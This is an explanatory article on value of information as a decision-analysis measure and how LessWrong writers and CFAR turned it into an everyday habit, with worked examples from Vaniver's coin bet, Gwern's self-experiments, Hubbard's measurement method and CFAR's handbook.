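# Value of information as an everyday rule: the version taught by CFAR and discussed on LessWrong

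## What value of information measures, and how Vaniver explained it

Value of information (VoI) is a measure from decision analysis, which models a choice by its options, probabilities and payoffs to find the best option. It is the expected gain from choosing after learning an answer instead of before, without subtracting the money, time or effort spent learning it. A company deciding how much to pay a consultant can calculate the VoI of the consultant's advice. Health economists use the measure when evaluating new treatments with uncertain effects, and engineers use it to plan inspections of structures.

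From 2010 on, some people began to apply the idea to their own purchases, health, work habits and careers, usually with much less arithmetic than a decision analyst would do. Many of them wrote on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and decision-making. Others attended the 2011 and 2012 workshops that grew into the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). CFAR, a nonprofit founded in 2012, runs workshops on the same subjects and has taught a class on VoI.

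A LessWrong user called Vaniver explained the arithmetic of value of information (VoI) in a post titled *Value of Information: Four Examples*. He was then a graduate student in operations research, a field that applies mathematics to practical decisions such as how much water a dam should release each month. He took the topic from a list published by Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, of articles he wanted to write but had no time for. Vaniver announced that he would use what he had learned in his decision theory classes, and took about a month to write the post. LessWrong's index page for the subject, *Value of Information*, dates the post to 22 November 2011 and uses Vaniver's definition word for word: "how much answering a question allows a decision-maker to improve its decision".

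### The calculation

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A person's prior is the set of probabilities they hold before seeing a piece of evidence, and their posterior is the set they hold afterwards.

To find the VoI of a question, take each answer it could have and work out which action would be best if that answer came back, and what that action's expected value would be. Average those values, giving each answer the weight of its present probability. Then subtract the expected value of the best action open to someone who never asks. In symbols:

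**VoI = E<sub>y</sub> [ max<sub>a</sub> E(U(a) | y) ] − max<sub>a</sub> E(U(a))**

Here *a* stands for an action, U(a) for how good its outcome is, and *y* for an answer. The bar means "given", so E(U(a) | y) is the expected value of the action under the posterior that follows answer *y*. In the left half of the formula, the person learns the answer before picking an action, while in the right half they pick without learning it.

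In this model VoI is never negative, because someone who is free to ignore an answer cannot do worse on average by having it. The value of perfect information, which is the VoI of learning the uncertain quantity exactly, is the most that any test of that quantity can be worth.

Subtracting one expected value from another gives the VoI in dollars only for someone who is neutral about risk, meaning they value a sure $10 and a 50% chance of $20 equally. For anyone else, VoI is the most they could pay for the answer without ending up worse off, which takes a little more work to calculate. Vaniver assumes risk neutrality, which is reasonable when the stakes are a few dollars.

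### The coin and the gum

In Vaniver's first example, a friend sticks a piece of gum to one face of a quarter, near the edge, and offers a bet. Playing costs $12, and the friend pays $24 if the coin lands gum down. If *p* is the chance of that, the expected profit is 24*p* − 12 dollars, so the bet is good only when *p* is above one half.

Neither player knows *p*. The gum might bias the coin in either direction, strongly or hardly at all. Vaniver starts from a uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. He grants there are reasons to be uncomfortable with this prior, but thinks any other would be hard to defend before seeing some evidence. A friend who proposes a strange bet may know something about gummed coins, so Vaniver rules this out by supposing that the two players have only just thought up the game.

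With a uniform prior, the average value of *p* is one half, so playing has an expected profit of zero, the same as refusing. The right-hand half of the formula is therefore $0.

Now the friend offers to flip the gummed coin once, with no money on it, before the player decides. Suppose it lands gum down. That result is more likely if *p* is high, so the player should shift belief towards the high values. To do this exactly, the player multiplies the prior density, which is 1 everywhere, by *p*, and then doubles it so that the total probability is 1. The posterior density is 2*p*, and the average of *p* under it is 2/3. The bet is now worth 24 × 2/3 − 12 = $4, so the player should take it.

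If the coin lands gum up, the same steps give a posterior density of 2 − 2*p* and an average of 1/3. The bet is then worth −$4, so the player refuses it and loses nothing. Before the flip, the two results are equally likely, so a player who will see the result can expect ½ × $4 + ½ × $0 = $2. Without the flip, the player could expect $0, so the flip is worth $2.

If the player were told the true *p*, they would accept whenever it was above one half. Averaging 24*p* − 12 over the values from ½ to 1, with zero for all lower values, gives $3. A single flip is therefore worth two thirds as much as knowing *p* exactly.

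Vaniver then changes the prior so that the player knows the coin always lands the same way but has no idea which way. One flip reveals the answer, and half the time that means a certain profit of $12, so the flip is now worth $6. He notes that beliefs in separate clusters tend to give a higher VoI than beliefs spread smoothly over a range.

| Belief about the coin beforehand | What the player learns | Chance that the player then bets | Average profit when betting | VoI |
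|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any *p* equally likely | One flip | ½ | $4 | $2 |
| Any *p* equally likely | *p* exactly | ½ | $6 | $3 |
| Always lands one way | One flip | ½ | $12 | $6 |

All of this value comes from the player being able to refuse. If the friend made the player commit before flipping the coin twice, and paid out on the second flip, the player would see just as many flips but gain nothing from the extra one.

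The post covers only one flip, but the same calculation works for more. With the uniform prior, two flips are worth exactly $2, the same as one. A player who has seen one gum-down flip intends to bet. If the second flip comes up the other way, the average of *p* returns to one half, where betting and refusing are equally good, so the player still has no reason to switch. Three flips are worth $2.40, because the second and third results together can overturn the first. The VoI of a batch of evidence is therefore not, in general, the sum of what each piece would be worth by itself, and someone who considers only the value of the next small test can stop too early.

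A reader of the post asked whether information has negative value when it brings bad news. In the reader's example, a player expects each of two slot machines to pay out half the time, but after many plays is nearly sure that one pays out a tenth of the time and the other a fifth. The player benefits from being able to switch to the better machine, but their prospects look worse than they did at the start. Vaniver replied that one calculates VoI before learning the answer, when each machine is as likely to be better than its average as worse. A player who already expected to end up believing those low rates should believe them now, and so would not be disappointed later.

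### Terrorism assessments in California

The second example comes from a study that Vaniver came across in his own research. Kleinmuntz and Willis wanted to work out, for the US Department of Homeland Security, what detailed anti-terrorism assessments in California would be worth. The state has hundreds of critical infrastructure sites, too many to analyse closely, but terrorism experts can give a quick opinion on each.

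Kleinmuntz and Willis surveyed the experts, who rated each site from 0 to 10 on how likely terrorists were to choose it if they attacked anywhere, and on how likely such an attack was to succeed. The experts rated deaths and economic loss from 0 to 7 on a logarithmic scale, on which each step stands for a multiple of the one below. A 3 for economic loss meant anything from $100 million to $1 billion. The prior was based on these ratings, and the more the experts disagreed, the more widely its probability had to be spread. Kleinmuntz and Willis already had figures for the cost and effectiveness of the protective measures available at the sites.

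The worst consequence in the experts' answers came to $6 billion, counting each life at $6 million. A detailed assessment of a site was worth at most $1.1 million, less than 1/5,000 of that amount.

The gap arises because an assessment would change little of consequence. Where the department obviously should pay for protection, or obviously should not, a closer look would very probably confirm the choice and so add nothing, however terrible an attack might be. A closer look could change the choice at borderline sites, but the department expected about the same value from protecting those sites as from leaving them alone, so a wrong choice would lose little value on average. Vaniver ties this to a saying among decision analysts that if a decision is hard, one should flip a coin.

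A borderline choice has a low VoI only if the remaining doubt is also narrow, so that neither option could turn out much better than the other. Vaniver therefore goes too far when he writes that the value of learning more at a site on the edge was "necessarily small". In his own coin bet, playing and refusing are equally good at the start, yet a flip is still worth between $2 and $6 against a $12 stake. One commenter calculated the value of perfect information when the difference in value between two options follows a bell curve. It is about 0.4 of the curve's standard deviation, a measure of its spread, if the options are equal on average, and about 0.08 if one leads by a full standard deviation. For a given amount of doubt, then, information is worth most when the options are equal. The low figures for California suggest that the experts' ratings had already left little room for an expensive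 mistake.

Kleinmuntz and Willis also considered a rule under which the department could not protect a site until it had done a detailed assessment. The highest figure rose from $1.1 million to $840 million, although the assessments were no more informative. Under this rule, skipping the assessment also means giving up the protection, and most of the $840 million is the value of that protection.

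Commenters on the post discussed the general form of this error. Analysts often draw a decision as a tree whose forks are either choices or chance events, and Vaniver suggested finding VoI by adding a fork for whether to run the test. Another commenter objected that the two branches might then differ in more than what the person knows, so comparing them would measure some other effect of the choice. The objection is right, because the difference between the branches is VoI only if the same actions are available on both. The California figures show how large the error can be.

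Vaniver thinks the $840 million shows the price of insisting on formal proof, of the kind a court would want, when rough probabilities are good enough to act on. He cautions in a footnote that quick expert estimates are easier to game than formal evidence, so a department that relies on estimates may do well to check the experts by assessing a few sites at random.

### The tick bite

About two years before he wrote the post, Vaniver found a tick on his upper arm. He pulled it off and then looked up the proper way to remove one. He points out that this is the wrong order, because the advice could no longer affect what he did. He had used a worse method, which raised his risk of infection.

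Some ticks carry Lyme disease, and he looked into a blood test. To his surprise, the recommendation was against testing anyone who had shown no symptoms after 30 days. The reason is false positives, results that wrongly indicate an infection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in a hundred symptom-free people has the disease, and that the test detects every infection but also comes back positive for 2% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 symptom-free people, 100 would correctly test positive and 198 would wrongly test positive, so about two in three people with a positive result would be healthy. If treatment isn't worthwhile at those odds, a positive result leads to the same action as a negative one, and the VoI of the test is zero.

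The test becomes worth taking once symptoms appear, because it can then distinguish Lyme disease from an ordinary rash, headache or fever. Until then, waiting to see whether symptoms appeared was a free and better way to find out.

The test's value of zero depends on the medical facts. A commenter knew a family who all had Lyme disease and had never shown the typical rash, and Vaniver answered that he had been watching for the whole list of symptoms. If infections without symptoms were common enough, or treatment harmless enough, a positive result would be a reason for treatment and the test would have some value. Another commenter described the same reasoning in a hospital. An elderly woman had classic symptoms of cancer, and a simple test would have shown whether she had it. The staff did not run the test because she needed treatment for something else first and the result would not have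 changed their plan.

The blood test might still have given peace of mind, but Vaniver treats that as a separate benefit and doesn't count it in VoI. He also doubts that it would have been a benefit overall. With a false positive rate of 2%, a healthy person has a 98% chance of relief and a 2% chance of a scare, and the trouble that follows a scare could easily outweigh the relief.

### "Answering", "improve" and "decision"

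Vaniver had the most difficulty with the post's last example, choosing a career, and he uses it mainly to show the limits of the method. He ends by revisiting three words in his definition.

"Answering" covers every answer the question might have, so it is a mistake to price the coin flip at $4 by picturing only the lucky result. VoI is a property of the question, and a person can work it out before any answer exists, whereas information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures the amount of information in the particular answer that arrives. Vaniver allows one shortcut for someone who already knows what the information costs. No answer can make the total value smaller, so that person can stop adding once one possible answer is likely and useful enough to cover the cost.

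The word "improve" excludes tests that people run for reassurance or to protect themselves from blame. The gain is the chance that the answer changes the decision, multiplied by how much better the new decision would be. If the gain is less than the cost of the test, he advises deciding without it.

VoI differs from curiosity because it depends on having a decision to make. Poker players would pay a great deal to see everyone's cards. Television viewers can see them and may enjoy the game more for it, but they should not pay much for the view because they have no bet to place.

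## Rough estimates for personal decisions

Six months after Vaniver's post, a LessWrong user asked what people gain by experimenting on themselves. Gwern Branwen replied in *Value of Information: 8 examples* (2012) with figures for trials of his own sleep, supplements and habits. Instead of using the full model, he multiplied the value of changing a habit by the chance that it needs changing and by the reliability of the trial. The calculations took him an afternoon, and readers found mistakes in several of them.

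### Gwern's trials on himself

Melatonin is a hormone that people take as a pill to help them sleep. Gwern had used it for years, spending about $10 a year, and was 80% sure that it worked for him. If a trial confirmed this, he would keep taking it and gain nothing from the trial. If it showed that melatonin did not work, he would stop buying it and save $10 a year for the rest of his life.

To compare a yearly saving with hours spent now, Gwern converted the saving to its present value, the single sum today that is worth as much as all the future savings. He discounted the future at 5% a year and divided the yearly saving by the natural logarithm of 1.05, which is the same as multiplying it by about 20.5. Saving $10 a year forever is therefore worth about $205 today, and saving it for only 50 years is still worth $182.50.

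He then took off 10% because the trial was imperfect, leaving $184, and multiplied by the 20% chance that melatonin did not work, which gave $36.80. At $7 an hour, roughly the minimum wage, that would pay for about five hours of work, but he guessed that he had spent 10 to 15. He wrote that he would have run the trial anyway, partly to try out his new sleep monitor and partly to have something neat to show people.

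The multiplier of about 20 makes many small improvements worth a little research, but it applies only to choices that recur. *How Do You Value Information?*, a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of someone who will buy coffee near the office every day for a year. That person might sensibly start by trying all five nearby shops. Someone in town for a weekend conference would have little reason to do so, unless they enjoy trying different shops.

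Gwern had asked Vaniver to check the post, and the most detailed reply corrected two points about melatonin. The value of perfect information is $41, not the $205 Gwern gave, because the calculation has to include the 80% chance that the answer changes nothing.

The other correction matters more. Gwern had reasoned that information which is 99% reliable is worth 99% as much as certainty, but an unreliable result, like that of Vaniver's Lyme test, may be too weak to change the decision. The commenter supposed that the trial gives the right answer 95% of the time, whether or not melatonin works. After a negative result, the chance that it works is still

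(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%

and pills this cheap are probably worth taking at 17%. Gwern answered that he had assumed, without realising it, that he would stop after one negative result.

He believed that melatonin cut his sleep by about 50 minutes a night, and his trial, which he describes in *Zeo sleep self-experiments*, found a reduction of 54 minutes. Fifty minutes a night is about 300 hours a year, or $2,100 at his hourly rate, so spending $10 on pills is worthwhile if the chance that they work is above about one in 200. Each negative result like the commenter's divides the odds that they work by 19, so two in a row would still leave a 1.1% chance. Stopping would have made sense only after three, so the VoI of a single trial was zero.

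A later commenter thought that even 17% was too low. If a trial misses a real effect one time in five, there is still a 46% chance that melatonin works after a negative result. The 46% figure is probably closer to the truth, because Gwern later calculated that he needed about 53 pairs of nights for an 85% chance of detecting the effect, and he had fewer than 50. Another reader pointed out that the estimate left out possible harmful side effects, which would make the trial more valuable because stopping would then save far more than the price of the pills.

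| Trial | What a result might change | Gwern's figure for VoI | His time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melatonin | Stop a $10-a-year habit | $37 | 10–15 hours |
| Vitamin D in the evening | Always take it in the morning | $67 | Under 10 hours |
| Vitamin D in the morning | Nothing | $0 | About half the evening trial |
| Adderall, a stimulant | Use of a drug costing $200 a year | $512 | 1–2 hours |
| Modafinil, a stimulant, by day | Drop an already rare use | Very small | Not estimated |
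| Low-dose lithium | Use of a $10-a-year supplement | $61 | Under an hour, plus analysis |
| Redshift, which reddens a screen at night | Almost nothing | About $0 | Very little |
| Meditation | How often to meditate | $3,150 | 45 hours, plus analysis |

The Adderall figure has a different fault. Gwern counted the $200 a year that he would save by not taking the drug, but he was not a regular user, so a negative result would save him nothing. The trial could benefit him only by persuading him to start. Let X be the present value of the extra work he would get done on Adderall. The pills for the trial cost $40 and a lifetime's supply has a present value of $4,099, so with a 50% chance of success the commenter found the trial worthwhile if X is above $4,179. In Gwern's version, a higher drug price makes the trial more valuable, which is right for someone already paying for the drug but wrong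 for a potential new user, for whom it makes the trial less valuable. The lithium calculation has a related error, since it multiplies the money saved by stopping by the 40% chance that lithium works instead of the 60% chance that it doesn't.

Gwern discussed the evening vitamin D trial again in van Nostrand and Branwen's *Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (2026), in which the writer Elizabeth van Nostrand asked him how he judged risks. The trial found that vitamin D late in the day harmed his sleep, and he still takes it only in the morning. But switching to the morning would have cost him nothing, so he could have gained most of the $67 value of the better habit without a trial. He told van Nostrand that he ran the trial out of curiosity.

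He made the opposite mistake with Redshift, underestimating the value of the trial. He expected it to confirm what he already believed, so he estimated that it was worth almost nothing, considering only the decision about his screen. The trial did confirm his belief, but the result impressed him enough that he later bought light bulbs that turn red over the course of the day.

### Choosing between two options

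A commenter on Vaniver's post offered a shortcut for choices between two options that doesn't require listing the possible test results. The commenter wrote that it is a mistake to spend more than one standard deviation of the difference in value to learn which option is better, or more than half a standard deviation if the distribution is symmetric.

Let D be the amount by which option B is better than option A, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Compared with always taking A, someone who chooses now can expect to gain *m* if *m* is positive, and otherwise zero. Someone who will first learn D gains D whenever it is positive. The positive part of any number *x* is (*x* + |*x*|)/2, so the difference between the two, which is the value of perfect information, is

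**(E|D| − |*m*|) / 2**

Two lines show that this never exceeds *s*/2:

Since E|D| ≤ |*m*| + E|D − *m*|, the value of information is at most E|D − *m*|/2. For every distribution, E|D − *m*| ≤ *s*, so the value is at most *s*/2.

The symmetry condition is therefore unnecessary. Vaniver's coin that always lands the same way reaches the limit. The bet either makes or loses $12, so *s* is $12, and knowing in advance which it will do is worth $6.

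In most choices, the value of the information is well below the limit. Another commenter pointed out that if D is certain to lie between 10 and 20, B is certainly better and the information is worthless, although *s* is nearly 3. The value is also below the limit when D follows a bell curve, at 0.4*s* for evenly matched options, 0.083*s* for a lead of one standard deviation, and under 0.01*s* for a lead of two. Whatever the shape of the curve, the value cannot exceed (√(*m*² + *s*²) − |*m*|)/2, which is 0.5*s* for evenly matched options and about 0.21*s* for a lead of one standard deviation.

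Suppose someone is choosing between two flats at the same rent (the figures here are invented). They think the flats are equally good, and are 90% sure that the true difference in value over a year's lease is less than $2,000 either way. On a bell curve, 90% of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation, *s*, is about $1,200. Knowing everything about both flats would be worth about $480. If the person already preferred one flat by $1,200, that knowledge would be worth only $100.

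They would learn only part of this from an evening visit to listen for noise. If they expect the visit to remove a quarter of the variance (the square of *s*), the resulting change in their estimate of D has a standard deviation of half of *s*, or $600. The visit is then worth about $240 if the flats are level and about $5 if one leads by $1,200. The same method works for two job offers. If *s* is $20,000, perfect information is worth about $8,000 when the offers are level and $1,700 when one leads by $20,000, so a few calls to former employees could easily be worth making in a close case.

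### Hubbard's method

A choice between jobs involves many separate unknowns, and the shortcut gives no way to choose which to investigate. Luke Muehlhauser's *How to Measure Anything* (2013) summarises the book of the same name by Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who developed a method for this problem. Hubbard's clients first define the decision and list the quantities it depends on. They state what they know about each quantity as a range, and he computes the VoI of each one. They measure the quantity with the highest VoI, recalculate, and repeat until no further measurement is worth its cost, then make the decision.

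The ranges are useful only if people are calibrated, meaning their 90% ranges contain the truth about 90% of the time. In some studies Hubbard cites, the ranges contained it only half the time. In one of his exercises, clients choose between two bets for an imaginary $1,000. The first wins if the true value falls inside their range, and the second is a spin of a dial that wins 90% of the time. A client who prefers the dial has given too narrow a range and should widen it until the two bets seem equally good. Clients also practise on questions with known answers and check each end of a range separately, since they should be 95% sure that the truth is below the upper end.

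In one of Hubbard's examples, an advertising campaign costs $5 million and earns $25 for each unit it sells, so it has to sell 200,000 units to break even. The marketing expert is 90% confident that it will sell between 100,000 and 1 million. Muehlhauser puts the value of perfect information at about $337,000. A commenter could not reproduce this from Hubbard's spreadsheet, but the bell-curve method used for the flats gives about $325,000, so the figure is roughly right. It is small compared with the expected profit of $8.75 million because the campaign is very likely to break even.

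Hubbard usually aims to spend about a tenth of the value of perfect information on a measurement, and sometimes as little as 2%, because the first few observations often tell people most of what they need. In one example, a company should invest in remote meetings if the median employee spends more than 7% of their time travelling to meetings that could be held remotely. Perfect information is worth $15,000, so Hubbard would spend about $1,500. The company samples ten employees and finds only one below 7%. If the median were below 7%, there would be at most about a 1% chance of finding so few. This is enough evidence to invest, even though the company still doesn't know the median precisely.

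By 1999 Hubbard had applied the method to about 20 large investments in information technology, each with 40 to 80 variables. Most of the variables had a VoI of zero. Clients had usually never measured the valuable ones, and had put the most effort into those with little or no value. He calls this the "measurement inversion", and says he saw it again in another 40 projects, in fields from military logistics to venture capital. One client, a British insurer, employed three or four people full time to score the complexity of planned software. Across more than 300 projects, the estimates based on their scores were on average no closer to the actual work than the project managers' first guesses.

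All of this evidence comes from Hubbard's own clients and models, and companies that hire a consultant may have unusually hard decisions. Readers of Muehlhauser's summary also suggested explanations in which no one chose badly at the start. If a company has measured a quantity for years, measuring it again will add little, so its remaining VoI should be low. And if only a few variables in 60 matter, a company that measures whatever is easiest will miss most of them. One reader, though, had seen people avoid informative measurements because the results might show that someone was not doing their job. *Analytics* (2014), a trade magazine, blames managers' intuition about what to measure. The insurer's case is good evidence of waste, but Hubbard's figures do not show that companies do worse than they would by picking variables at random.

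### Judging information afterwards

Gwern eventually ran into a similar problem with his own experiments. He told van Nostrand that he had mostly stopped them because he was "measuring precisely the wrong things". On his best days he became absorbed in one project, skipped the gym and went to bed late, so those days counted as bad ones in his records. He still sometimes calculates VoI when he designs a trial, mainly to make himself consider how useful the result would be, and then decides by intuition.

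Mr. Keating's *Evaluating the ROI of Information* (2025) skips the calculation and sorts information after the fact. Information is trivia if he wanted only entertainment, and "effective information" if it had a measurable effect on him. In between is material that he thought he was learning from but that changed nothing. His father, a marathon runner, gives him running advice that he uses at once, but the running books his father recommends only make him feel motivated. Their talks about personal finance have no effect, but two recommended books helped him design a financial plan.

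Keating adds a way to notice which sources, and in which form, change his behaviour. Gwern had made a similar complaint about the entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, who logged a third of a million emails along with his keystrokes, phone calls and steps. The only benefit Gwern could find was that Wolfram had learned not to join email threads too early in the day, because many would resolve themselves.

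Judging information in hindsight can mislead when it had only a small chance of changing a decision. GiveWell's post describes a couple who take a long trip together before committing to each other, with a 10% chance of learning that they are incompatible. Nine times out of ten the trip changes nothing, and by Keating's test its information was worth nothing, although the trip may have been well worth taking to find out. Information can also change behaviour for the worse. Keating's categories are more useful for keeping a record of many books and conversations, which would give him a realistic estimate of how likely the next one is to affect what he does.

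A newer trial of melatonin shows how a forecast can miss a benefit. In *Melatonin Self-Experiment Results* (2025), silentbob's girlfriend prepared a glass of water containing no melatonin, one drop or two drops on each of 60 nights, without revealing which. silentbob fell asleep in about 25 minutes with melatonin and 35 without, a difference of about 60 hours over a year, and decided to keep taking one drop a night. The post contains no VoI estimate, and one made beforehand would probably have been based on feeling more awake in the morning, the main effect silentbob hoped for. The trial found no convincing improvement there, and silentbob had given little thought to falling asleep faster.

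## How CFAR and LessWrong turned the calculation into a habit

Few people will do this kind of arithmetic before buying a gadget or changing how they run a meeting. CFAR's founders and several LessWrong writers wanted people to think of VoI without doing the arithmetic, and between 2011 and 2016 they shortened the idea from a full calculation to a paragraph in a handbook.

### From a workshop exercise to a five-second reaction

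The minicamp of summer 2011, a few months before Vaniver's post, included an exercise called "Value of Information". An organiser described it in a comment on Anna Salamon's *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), which advertised that year's camps. Participants learned the technical details of calculating VoI and practised paying attention to three kinds of scope: how much something costs, how long it lasts and how often it happens.

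These questions help because small, repeated losses rarely feel important. Suppose an office worker loses two minutes of concentration to a noisy fan every working day and will keep the same desk for three years. The loss adds up to about 25 hours. If there is a one in ten chance that a quieter desk is free, finding out is worth two and a half hours of the worker's time.

In November 2011 Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong writer, read Vaniver's post and thought VoI seemed a valuable concept, but at first did nothing with it. He then asked himself how he could be sure of using it when it mattered. He borrowed an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who held that people have to recognise when a reasoning skill applies and respond automatically, within about five seconds.

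Sotala saw that he could go wrong by acting when more information would be valuable, or by looking for more when it wouldn't be. He tried to correct only the first mistake, which he thought was the worse problem for him. Hesitation before a big decision, or a small nagging doubt before a lesser one, could serve as a warning. He considered responding to these feelings with a deliberate VoI evaluation, but expected to be too lazy to do it.

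He made more progress with a concrete case, in which he was about to reveal something embarrassing about himself in a public conversation online. He couldn't predict how people would react, and a mistake might be costly, so he decided to keep quiet for the time being and watch how they responded to similar subjects. From this he drew six steps:

1. Notice a moment of doubt or hesitation before doing something.
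2. Picture the various consequences.
3. Compare the most important ones, and ask whether it would matter much which of them happened.
4. If it would, ask how surprising each of them would be.
5. If several would be unsurprising, ask whether more information would probably make at least one of them seem more surprising.
6. If so, wait and gather information. If not, do whatever looks best now, or flip a coin if the options are close.

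The steps don't include considering what someone might lose by gathering the information. This matters little in Sotala's example, because he could still make the revelation later but couldn't take it back. But someone who follows the same steps when deciding whether to rent a flat may lose it to another tenant in the meantime.

Step 5 is also faulty because it only concerns what Sotala expects to happen, while his starting condition was that extra information might change his mind about what to do. A negative result on Vaniver's Lyme test would make an infection more surprising, so someone following the steps would lean towards taking the test, even though no result would have changed the treatment.

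Sotala doubted that the procedure was quick enough to count as a five-second skill. He also recognised that it would miss big decisions that don't feel big, since nobody hesitates over those, and he left that problem for another time.

### Twenty-dollar trials

A year later, from 16 to 18 November 2012, CFAR ran a workshop for entrepreneurs. In an hour-long session on the second morning called "Expected value of information", participants guessed the value of information they could easily gather and of new policies they could try. CFAR told them to look for $20 investments that might return $2,000 and to get used to affordable experiments that "probably won't work".

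A $20 trial with a possible return of $2,000 breaks even if it has a 1% chance of success. If the chance is actually 2%, someone who runs 50 such trials will spend $1,000 and get back $2,000 on average, but there is still a 36% chance that all 50 will fail. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that the trials were a mistake. But a 2% chance and a 0.2% chance both feel like a long shot, and at 0.2% the same 50 trials would return only $200 on average. The $20 also leaves out the person's time, which in many experiments is worth more than the money spent.

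CFAR's *Rationality Checklist*, from the same month, has 24 items, one of which concerns VoI: "I consciously think about information-value when deciding whether to try something new". The item also covers investigating something the person is doubtful about. The next item, on quantifying consequences of any kind, includes two of the minicamp's questions, how long and how often. Readers mark when they last used each habit, from "never" to "today / yesterday". CFAR describes the list as a personal wish-list of habits and warns against treating it as a score.

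Both examples for the VoI item come from Yudkowsky. In one, he ordered a $20 exercise ball to see whether sitting on it would make him more alert or ease the strain on his back. He gives no estimate, but some invented numbers show why the purchase could be sensible. If there is a 5% chance of a benefit worth $1 a day for two years, the expected benefit is

0.05 × 730 × $1 = $36.50

which is more than the price. The result depends heavily on how long the benefit lasts. If he would lose interest in the ball after a year, the figure falls to $18.25 and he should keep his $20.

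The $36.50 is the value of buying the ball, and only part of that is VoI. Someone who doesn't buy it loses the chance to sit on it as well as the information, so the comparison has the same fault as the $840 million figure for California. If a friend offers to lend him a ball for a week, the VoI can be calculated separately. Without the loan, his best option is to buy a ball, for an expected gain of $16.50. If the loan would show for certain whether a ball works for him, he could buy one only in the 5% of cases where it does, for an expected gain of 0.05 × $710 = $35.50. The VoI is the difference, $19. The distinction makes no practical difference for most everyday purchases, but it matters whenever the buyer can find out before paying.

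In the other example, Salamon's nagging about the value of information persuaded Yudkowsky to try writing with a partner beside him, which he had put off for several months. He reports that he then wrote four times as many words a day. This is one person's count with no comparison period described, and CFAR presumably chose the example because it went well. Even so, a much smaller improvement would have gained him far more writing than a day's trial could have lost, and by delaying he kept writing at the slower rate for months.

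The habit helps only after someone has settled on a question. "Privileging the Question", an April 2013 post by Qiaochu Yuan that LessWrong also files under VoI, discusses how people come to have their questions. Yuan complains that people give attention to questions someone else has put in front of them, such as those in the news, without asking whether other questions deserve it more. A person could judge correctly that one more article on gun control would change their view, and never notice that they have no decision to make about it. Yuan's advice filters out such questions before any estimate begins, but it doesn't provide a way to rank the rest.

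### One paragraph in the handbook

Duncan Sabien's *Participant Handbook* (2021) discusses VoI in "Units of Exchange", a chapter on trading time, money and effort against one another, as part of its treatment of diminishing returns. VoI has no chapter or glossary entry of its own. Sabien did most of the writing in 2016, and CFAR made the handbook public in 2020. He defines VoI as "how much better you expect your life to be based on the information", and describes this as a balance between how much difference the information could make and how likely it is to make it.

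Sabien's example is a search for plane tickets. If the first ticket costs $1,500, most people glance down the page to see whether any are below $1,000. They keep looking if another ten minutes might save them $500, and stop when they seem to have seen everything. If the chance of that saving were one in ten, the ten minutes would be worth $50. Sabien doesn't do this calculation, because he thinks most people grasp the principle by instinct, and he advises them to apply it everywhere it makes sense. He assumes that information has diminishing returns, but in Vaniver's coin example the third flip was worth more than the second.

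The instinct may not carry over to other decisions as easily as Sabien hopes. A traveller can see how much there is to gain because a ticket website shows dozens of prices side by side, but someone choosing a career or wondering whether to try an exercise ball has no such list. In the same chapter, Sabien cites research which found that people are sensitive to quantities when they can compare options directly or know the subject well, but may otherwise barely notice them. In one study, people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

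The minicamp's questions of scope reappear in a part of the chapter that has nothing to do with information. A shopper is choosing between microwaves at $89, $199 and $389, and Sabien points out that a microwave lasts about nine years and heats thousands of meals, so a slow one can waste an hour every month. A later chapter on planning recommends gathering information before trying to change a bad habit, but doesn't connect this advice to VoI. Readers who want the calculation can find it in Vaniver's LessWrong post, which Sabien includes in the further reading.

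"Units of Exchange" has the label "Established and confirmed", the highest of CFAR's five levels of confidence. CFAR reserves it for concepts that researchers have repeatedly confirmed and for interventions that reliably have large effects. The mathematics of VoI meets the standard for a concept, but Sabien cites no trial of whether teaching people about VoI improves their decisions. The chapter on planning has the same label and much better support, from a meta-analysis of 94 studies and 8,461 participants. In it, people who planned a specific response to a specific cue did better than controls by 0.65 standard deviations.

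The versions differ in how much of the original calculation they keep:

| Version | Range of possible answers | Chance of changing the choice | Size of the gain | Cost of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minicamp exercise, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with questions of scope | Yes |
| Sotala's six steps, 2011 | Partly, as consequences | No, only a change in expectations | Roughly | No |
| "Expected value of information" session, 2012 | Success or failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
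| CFAR's checklist item, 2012 | No | No | In the next item | Only in an example |
| Sabien's handbook paragraph, 2016 | No | Yes | Yes | In the advice on when to stop |

The checklist item is the shortest version, but it works only as a reminder for someone who already knows what VoI is. The handbook paragraph is more useful to a newcomer because it keeps both quantities a person has to multiply. It mainly leaves out the range of possible answers. A reader who pictures only the cheap ticket makes the mistake Vaniver warned about, pricing the coin flip at $4 instead of $2.

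### Evidence that the teaching works

Several people who attended the early workshops say they went on to use VoI. One, who came to the July 2012 minicamp, uses it to persuade friends to do research before buying anything expensive, and to decide how much effort to put into negotiating with clients. Another attended in both 2011 and 2012 and counts VoI calculations among the skills they use every day. CFAR's staff used it too. In 2013 Salamon, one of the founders, would suggest trying a new meeting format because it was "high VOI".

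Brandon Reinhart, a game developer who attended in 2011, applied the idea to the workshops. In a comment on Salamon's announcement, he advised people who were unsure about paying $1,500 to estimate what they had already gained from LessWrong and what it would be worth to clear up the points that still confused them. He added that anyone put off by the price could wait, because more people would write about the new camps if they went well. This is a good use of VoI because waiting can be an easy way to learn more, but reports from people who chose to write will probably be too favourable.

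Most of these accounts come from discussions of upcoming workshops, where satisfied customers are most likely to speak up. None compares the writer's decisions before and after learning about VoI. The attendee who advises friends on expensive purchases admitted it was hard to tell whether the skills had made a significant difference.

At the end of the 2011 minicamp, participants filled in an anonymous survey, with instructions to be accurate instead of positive. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers averaged 9.3 for whether they were glad they came, 6.9 for whether their epistemic rationality (their ability to form true beliefs) had improved, and 6.9 for whether their lives would go significantly differently. The last result surprised Salamon most.

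One reader objected that people rate almost anything about 7. An organiser partly agreed, saying that ratings at CFAR's weekly test sessions hardly varied and didn't seem to match how much people visibly enjoyed themselves. A former trainer thought it more useful to test what participants had learned. That would be easy for VoI, since an instructor could describe a gummed coin and ask what a flip is worth. None of Salamon's published survey results are about VoI, and participants rated their own improvement before they had gone home and tried to use what they had learned.

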